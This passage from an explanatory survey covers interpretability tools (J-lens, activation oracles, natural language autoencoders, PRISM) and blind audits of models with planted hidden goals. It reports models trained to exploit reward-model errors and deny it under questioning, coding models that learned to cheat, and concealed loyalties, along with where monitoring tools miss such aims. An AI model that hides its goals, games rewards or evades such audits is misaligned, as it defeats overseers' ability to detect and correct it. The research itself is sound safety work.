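2. For each text, work out how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final-layer activation at t and at each later position t′. The answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. If raising the fifth number at layer ℓ by 0.01 raises the third number at the end by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.
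3. Average these tables over all the positions and texts. This gives one matrix for each layer:

   J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

4. Multiply a new activation by this matrix, apply the usual normalisation and unembedding, and rank the tokens:

   J-lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text would mix a concept's general effect on what the model says with its particular role in that text. Including later positions matters because a concept the model is using now may not be the next word. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers actually stop one layer short of the end, since the last layer sometimes adds noise.)

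*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the list shifts to words like "legs" and "claws".

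Larger models can give more striking readouts. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it wrote only 49, but the J-lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

An older method called the tuned lens also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens does, but is worse at revealing intermediate steps. On a prompt where the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the layer where the J-lens's output began to make sense.

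### Swapping one concept for another

The model might not use the information in these readouts, just as some models didn't use the rhyme information that Ma and Rui's probes found in them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. The J-lens gives each token its own direction at each layer, so they measured how much of an activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, then swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The swap changed Sonnet 4.5's completion of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6.

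They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate fact. The swap made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" direction contains some "8". They swapped the answers instead, at various depths, and found that swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

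One edit can also change the answers to several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. Across 16 types of question, though, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the edit's strength was doubled. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a few J-lens directions, typically up to 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance beyond what random directions would explain, but it still has a large effect. In one test, the researchers found directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part redirected the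 answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the remainder redirected the answer on only 6%.

This is stronger evidence than most probes provide, since the edits change the model's conclusions in specific, predictable ways. But it mostly concerns facts and short calculations, and none of these swaps changed an aim that persists across tasks.

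### What the lens misses

The most obvious limit of the basic J-lens is that it can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the person reading the output has to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues have a first method for longer phrases but think it needs work.

The lens also lists words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they are related. Chalmers's worry about finding "kill" and "humans" active in a network therefore applies to these readouts too.

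Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens misses them. Some readouts from later layers make no sense either.

A readout can also include many related words. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the first item in a list, "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the estimate of 25 active concepts is too high because several tokens may express one idea. An alarming word in a readout might likewise appear only because it is related to something harmless.

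The lens's most important limit for finding hidden objectives is that a model can use information the lens doesn't show. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break the line at about the right width, which requires some record of the line's length. No numbers appear in the readout while it does this, but they do appear when someone asks how long the line is, and swapping them changes the reply.

In other cases the word appears but has no effect on the task. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of processing automatic, and they warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic too if training reinforced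 it enough. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient to catch misalignment.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. He had worked on both of the negative SAE studies, so he had reason to be skeptical. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he says he is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it.

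Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia replicated what Nanda considers the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts to build the lens. Of their more detailed experiments, those with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the three made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The multi-step recall result also looked weaker on closer inspection. Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, as the sceptic would expect. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model may not need to identify France first. It could combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities and get Paris in a single step. He doesn't think this explains Anthropic's results, given the difference in depth between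 the two kinds of swap, but the clearest evidence for a causal intermediate step still comes from Claude models.

Many of Qwen's tokens are Chinese phrases, which can express more in one token than English usually does. The replication also found that on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed tokens meaning "what does this mean". In an example the team picked out, steering against these tokens made Qwen miss the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", which it normally recognised, and praise the egg's nutritional value instead. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, and steering can change a model's output simply by breaking the model. If the finding holds up, English-language models may have similar concepts that the J-lens can't show because no single token expresses them.

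Nanda expects the J-lens to be about as useful as SAEs and to take fewer resources to build. He thinks SAEs probably capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones. He wants to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models, partly because of the paper's readouts from safety tests and from models with planted flaws. He sees it mainly as a way to generate hypotheses early in an investigation, and he expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He wouldn't be surprised if the lens didn't help at all in any particular case, but he adds that almost no existing interpretability method would meet a higher standard.

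## Models trained to describe activations in words

A vocabulary lens produces a list of words, and the reader has to work out how they are related. A sentence can state the relation, so several teams have trained language models to take an activation as input and write about it in English. Activation oracles answer questions about the activation, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe it without being given a question.

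### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a question to one like this:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer, for one or more positions.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
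3. Early in the oracle's own computation, add each recorded activation v to the oracle's activation h at the matching placeholder:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

4. Let the oracle write its answer as usual.

‖v‖ is the length of v, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. The same oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without retuning.

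The training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle receives activations from a conversation and answers a question about the assistant's instructions, such as what tone to take. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In more than half, it receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. Any text can supply these examples, because the text contains the answer.

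None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models, but the oracles could still read some secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model. On Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word models, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the models that obey encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people and then gave the models only a name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered 35%. The oracles could not have taken these facts from the text, which didn't contain them.

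### How a question can prompt a guess

The released oracles did much worse on ordinary reasoning. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that about half the answers in one test were generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. Other answers were specific but wrong. While the target model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

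The oracle is a capable language model, so it can use the question to produce a plausible answer without using much information from the activation. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train it to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even when its confidence is low. It can also draw on its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered at least as well without the activations.

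A correct answer may also come from nearby text. Most of an oracle's training rewards it for recovering neighbouring words, which anyone with the transcript can read. To test whether an oracle reads more than the text, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with key information missing, then inserted identical words into its reasoning in both cases. An oracle that read the model's confusion should have given different answers. The oracle they tested gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it said information was missing 59% of the time when the puzzle was complete.

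Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built the NLA, had similar trouble when they trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6. Small changes in a question's wording moved the scores by about 10%. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's explanation of the model's answer was an invented story about memorable brand names.

Some of these problems seem fixable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had Claude split a model's chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part whose answers weren't in the text of the first part. Training on these questions, along with several smaller changes, raised the oracle's chance-corrected score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. They also found that some yes-or-no results had understated the oracles' ability. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because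 it kept answering "No", but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, they took ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. This helps when wrong answers vary, but sometimes they repeat. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle answered "the number 10" for problem after problem when asked what number a model was about to produce.

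### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA removes the question. It consists of two language models:

- The verbaliser takes a single activation h and writes a description z.
- The reconstructor reads only z and produces an activation ĥ.

Both start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the squared error:

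loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

Training can't begin with the squared error alone, because a fresh copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 read the openings of many texts and summarise what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the last activation of the opening, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained about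 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. For the open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, and the description's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖².
3. An update makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions with the highest rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.
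4. Another update reduces the reconstructor's error on those same descriptions.

By the end, the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates up to 500 tokens about each activation. Covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

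Some findings are more convincing because the verbaliser isn't asked a question. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The verbaliser couldn't have taken the idea from a question, as an oracle could if it were asked whether the user seemed Russian. But the verbaliser is still a language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

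### Checking the descriptions

A description can lower the squared error without being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. A readable description could also carry information to the reconstructor that a person wouldn't notice, through the order of its bullet points or an odd choice of words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before reconstruction. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences reduced the variance explained more, but compression also removes real information.

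These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording but weaker evidence against a code in the content, since a false detail survives translation. False claims related to the text's subject helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did.

The descriptions also agreed well with the SAE features active at the same point. Because the features tend to be broader than the descriptions, this agreement is better evidence for the descriptions' general subject than for their details.

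The NLA often confabulated, or made false statements. For example, it claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, when the text didn't. A judge model checked many of the NLA's claims against the texts and found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were right more often than one-off claims. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

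Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLAs for themes and repetition, including when they audit models with planted goals or look for signs that a model suspects a test without saying so. They derived these heuristics from claims about the text, which anyone can check, and the heuristics may not hold for claims about what a model is thinking.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction is the wrong test of a description. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation does. A false detail can help reconstruction if the reconstructor has learned which activations that detail goes with.

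Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found plenty of such details. They checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one case, from another NLA that they trained themselves, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". But a judge who saw only the released NLAs' descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions are evidently full of information, much of it in a form that nobody should take literally. (A claim the text doesn't support may still be true of the model's computation, so the percentages don't measure that kind of error.)

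When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in Claude's NLAs stayed roughly flat. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement, but neither found that training makes descriptions more truthful.

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must output a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two options, but left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best single guess is still zero and the description earns no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, a task where "horizontal" does help. Across three models,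 this cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, which is still a majority. The descriptions contained about as much useful information as before.

Another option is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only for a short final stage. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations.

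More training can also make an NLA less useful. After the first 100 of 500 steps, its descriptions got worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem and when the author of a passage had lived, even though reconstruction kept improving. An auditor who chose the NLA with the highest variance explained could therefore get less useful descriptions.

Editing a description tests whether the model uses the information in it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model at a single token, as they had with the rabbit rhyme. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't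 mention odd numbers, so it must have done more than promote a word. But the original behaviour was fragile, and didn't appear when the team tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

### Recovering a list of instructions

An agent often works under many instructions at once, and a general description may cover only the main one. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a tool that reads the activations from the last 128 tokens of a model's reply and lists the instructions the model was given. After a supervised stage, they trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

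reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of real instructions that appear in the list, and hallucination is the share of listed items that have no support. A five-item list that recovers four of five instructions and invents one item scores 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72, with no length penalty.

PRISM's average coverage was 0.767, compared with 0.536 for an activation oracle trained on the same target model and 0.590 for GPT-5.5, which saw the reply but no activations. Some prompts gave the target model a goal and told it to hide that goal. PRISM recovered the hidden goal 84% of the time, the oracle 44% and GPT-5.5 56%.

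These covert goals were written in the prompt, so a monitor with access to the prompt could read them. The chocolate model learned its goal in training, and the goal doesn't appear in any prompt, so PRISM's results may not carry over to goals learned that way.

Gressel and colleagues eventually want to identify the instructions that steer a model, but their answer key records only what the prompt contained. PRISM also recovered about 62% of the adversarial instructions in 1,500 harmful prompts, even though the model complied with none of those prompts. As Chalmers warned about propositions in general, finding an instruction represented in a model doesn't show what attitude the model takes to it. An auditor would need to compare the instructions PRISM recovers with what the model did.

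### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether training an oracle on a particular model makes it especially good at interpreting that model. They used their copies of a model that each hide a secret word. They trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations and compared these oracles with one trained on the original model.

The oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time for copies that were trained only on the word game and would give hints. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret named it 35% of the time. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

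A probe on the oracle's activations could identify the hidden word well above chance even when the oracle didn't name it, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in a group of middle layers partly restored the answer, so the problem seems to be in how the oracle puts what it represents into words. One possible reason is that the secret left a trace in every activation the oracle trained on, and a trace that is always present doesn't help the oracle choose between answers. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments don't settle whether this is the reason.

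An auditor could avoid the problem by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model that lacks the flaw. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied an NLA to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's and recovered the secret word for most of their test models. But if an aim developed gradually during pretraining, there may be no earlier version without it.

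The blind spot is avoidable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA from the chocolate model itself, and its descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, but only when the NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint. An NLA for a later layer named individual biases but not the idea that connects them.

### Asking the model itself

An easier alternative to these methods is to ask the model about its behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking high-risk economic gambles, without describing the behaviour in the data. Models trained on the gambles could still describe themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure. Asking can therefore reveal some fine-tuned dispositions. But unlike Anthropic's chocolate model, these models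 were not trained to conceal their behaviour.

Researchers can also train a model to report on its internals more accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions such as what an internal feature represents and what would happen if someone patched an activation. Researchers can check answers about patching by experiment, so training can reward accuracy instead of plausibility. Karvonen and colleagues note that the models explained their own computations better than a different model could. That suggests they have some privileged access to their internals, though predicting the effect of a patch is very different from reporting a goal.

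Bazzani and Mossing made a fairly direct comparison between asking a model and reading its activations. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essayist's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. With nearly every wording, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. It had apparently picked up information about the writers that it couldn't use when answering from the document. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the document alone, so an auditor may not need the activations for this sort of question.

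Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer using an NLA to asking the model a follow-up question. When the model rereads the whole conversation to answer, it can draw conclusions it hadn't reached when it acted, whereas the verbaliser sees only one activation from that moment. The answer also depends on the model's honesty, while the verbaliser's reward depends only on reconstruction.

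## Audit tests on models with planted goals

A tool that describes activations is useful to an auditor only if it helps them find the model's goals. Researchers test this by planting a goal in a model, giving the model to people or AI agents who don't know the goal, and counting how often they find it. Anthropic trained the chocolate model for this kind of test.

### Planting a motive

A developer can easily train a model to put chocolate in recipes but has much less control over why the model does it. The researchers therefore taught the model a reason before they taught it any behaviour. They continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written blog posts, paper abstracts, company memos and webinar transcripts about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. These supposed errors include preferring Python variable names in camelCase and marking down answers that tell users to see a doctor.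 Some of the documents cited an invented University of Oxford study.

After this stage, the model had learned about the errors but exploited them about as often as before. The researchers then fine-tuned it on answers that exploited 47 of the errors, leaving out any example where one of the other five could have come up. After that, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploiting the same 47.

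Two checks suggest that the model learned more than the 47 habits it was trained on. After fine-tuning, it exploited the five held-out errors much more often, although no training example had shown it doing so. It also picked up new errors from its prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like blocks of code, and asked about a different article. The model followed new preferences like this one more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. Before fine-tuning, the attribution made almost no difference.

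These checks show that a model has a goal in the predictive sense. Anthropic counts a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including new ones, whether or not the network represents the objective internally.

At first, the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore made one of the 52 errors a supposed tendency of reward models to give extremely low scores to answers that mention such errors. They also added hostile questioning to the reinforcement learning, so that the model practised not admitting what it was doing.

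### Four teams of auditors

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, including a pretraining corpus in which 1 document in 10,000 was about the invented errors. The fourth could only send the model prompts. To win, a team had to identify more than 90% of the errors and explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, one of the five held-out errors.

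| Team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Working hours to the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Yes, but used only the data | No | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | No | No | Not found after 14 or more | 70 or more |

The key discovery was that the model had learned about the invented errors. A team could then get the full list by searching the data or prompting the model.

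Team 1 was a single researcher in New York. Anthropic had planned one team with SAEs, but split it in two after this researcher finished before most of the Californian colleagues were awake. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features active at its final full stop. After almost 200 others, the researcher found a feature for reward-model errors. In the training data, the invented documents activated this feature most strongly.

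Team 2 first catalogued odd behaviours, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers, and looked for features with similar directions. One of these features led the team to scratchpad markers that Anthropic had accidentally left in 44 of about 70,000 training examples. The team used the markers to prefill replies and found more odd behaviours. When it put a list of the behaviours into a prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model errors.

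Team 3 began the model's replies with a fake hidden scratchpad in which the model was reminding itself what not to mention. The team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study among hundreds of continuations. It was about to search the data for those terms when its search for the name Carlos Mendoza succeeded by luck, because the AI that wrote the documents often gave people that name.

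Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. The team came close at times, as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each quirk directly. They could in principle have learned the cause from the model, which would describe all 52 errors to anyone who asked about the Oxford study by name.

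### Did the model or its training data give the answer?

All three winning teams found the documents, so their success may have depended more on the data than on the tools. Anthropic tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Using Team 1's sentence as the query, a small open model ranked one of the invented documents 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't extract anything hidden in the model. Team 1's feature may have been active just because the sentence and the documents both discuss badly behaved AI.

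SAEs did better than semantic search when the prompt didn't resemble the documents. If the prompt was a conversation in which the model exploited an error, such as by adding chocolate to a recipe, semantic search usually failed, but features for reward-model errors were still among the active ones. Across 100 ordinary chats, 83 features were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, and two of them were about reward-model errors. An auditor could read 83 features in an afternoon. But the researchers already knew the objective when they thought of looking at this marker, and they thought of it only after noticing that one of these features was often active there.

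The researchers concluded that interpretability can help in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to know whether it helps in practice. That seems right, because results from four teams of different sizes can't support much of a comparison between methods, even though the fastest team used SAEs.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found the replica harder to question. Two indirect methods had worked on the original. The simulated user mentioned the errors in 1.2% of transcripts when the model wrote both sides of a conversation, and the model revealed them 11.4% of the time when it completed a third-person text about an assistant behaving strangely. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the replica after training against hostile questions, although that training hadn't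 covered either method. Anthropic had cut its secrecy training short for technical reasons, which may be why the original revealed more.

The replication also used an ordinary SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents, which suggests that the model had connected these behaviours with what it had read. But in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

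### Auditing without the training data

A real model may have no set of documents that explains its flaw, so in 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the auditor and, in some runs, withheld the training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it didn't know about the original study. The agent could always talk to the chocolate model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained only on generic text. The researchers report that agents in earlier work succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them.

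Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the root motive in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA, and in under 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found a description that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual errors, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. It didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

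This is a real improvement, but an agent with an NLA still failed about six times in seven. The result depended on reading the layer just before the model's midpoint, since the later-layer NLA did not reveal the motive. The researchers chose that layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have such work to guide them and could easily pick the wrong layer.

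It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the chocolate model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this latent knowledge. If so, some descriptions may come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation. They could still give an auditor a lead, but this possibility weakens the case that the text accurately describes the activation.

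Agents sometimes did worse with more data. When they could search the whole training set, they assumed that the fault came from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and mostly searched that data. When they had only the pretraining corpus, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The NLA helped agents that had all the data, but not those that had only the pretraining corpus. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and was mainly useful for connecting a behaviour to its cause.

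The J-lens gives a cruder reading of the same model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens's top 25 words at the start of each reply for the chocolate model and a version without the planted objective. "Reward" and "bias" kept appearing for the chocolate model, whether the prompt asked for a banana bread recipe, about the model itself or for 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared for the other version, or when they applied the logit lens to the chocolate model.

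The multiplication prompt is the most interesting case because nothing about it suggests rewards. The two words therefore appear across unrelated tasks, as they should if they reflect a standing objective, though an edit that removed the chocolate would be stronger evidence. The two words also appeared among ordinary ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and the researchers knew which two to count.

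They also tested a model whose flaw was partly unplanned. Its developers had trained it on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from real model development. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in broader ways that nobody had trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in chats but not in coding tasks where it worked as an agent.

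One test prompt asked this model to write a credit-card number checker, a task with no opportunity to cheat. The researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. The lens's word list included "code", "request" and "prompt" for a clean version of the model, but "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" for the flawed one. Across 40 coding prompts, the lens showed far more words of this second kind for the flawed model.

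But the words already appeared once the model had read the documents, before any reinforcement learning. They may therefore partly reflect what the model had read about cheating rather than an aim to cheat, in line with Chalmers's distinction between representing something and aiming at it. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so it doesn't come only from the documents. On prompts that didn't involve coding, the lens showed nothing unusual at any stage, so an auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have missed the signal.

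### From evidence to a right answer

In both J-lens tests, the people reading the words already knew what was wrong with the model. An auditor who doesn't know may have the same evidence and still get the answer wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which range from obvious ones, such as flattery, to ones that appear only in certain contexts, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of arguing against AI regulation. The team planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it (example conversations or synthetic documents) with two methods of training the model to deny it. Before models were trained to deny their behaviour, those taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test questions, and those taught with conversations on about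 9%. The more effective kind of denial training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An AI agent investigated each model using 13 sets of tools, 16 times with each set. At the end of a run, it could submit up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI judged any of them to be right. This criterion is fairly generous, since a developer who received ten guesses would still have to work out which to believe.

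The agent succeeded about 37% of the time when it could only converse with the target. The two best tools were both black-box, and with either one the agent succeeded more than 50% of the time. In both, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and gives the agent the results. One tool has the target write messages as if it were the user, and the other has it continue ordinary text.

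The first method worked well on a model that gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent is unlikely to think of claiming to work at Anthropic, but some of the user messages the model wrote said that the user was a researcher there, because its training conversations had involved such users. These messages triggered the praise when they were sent back to the model as real ones.

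White-box tools helped mainly on the easier targets, and activation oracles helped most. Among models taught with documents and given the weaker denial training, agents with an oracle did better than agents that could only converse with the model on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On one of these, opposition to AI regulation, the success rate rose from 0% to 88%. SAEs and the logit lens helped less, though an SAE sometimes clearly indicated the behaviour. In one case, the most active features on 50 generic prompts included several about AI governance and regulation.

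Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a judge model the hidden behaviour and a tool's output, and had it decide whether the output was enough to identify the behaviour. Many tools that passed this test didn't make the agent more successful, partly because the agent often used a good tool only five to ten times before it went back to chatting. Noisy output was another reason. Steering a model towards honesty sometimes made it sound misaligned in ways it wasn't, and lists of SAE features included many unrelated to the flaw. The agent also sometimes mistook the hidden behaviour for an incidental quirk.

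Evidence looks very different to someone who already knows the answer. A feature about regulatory frameworks seems decisive to someone who knows that the model opposes regulation, but unremarkable to someone who doesn't. The J-lens results on flawed models have the same limitation as the judge's test. Better agents may close some of the gap by using the same tools more often and checking more hypotheses.

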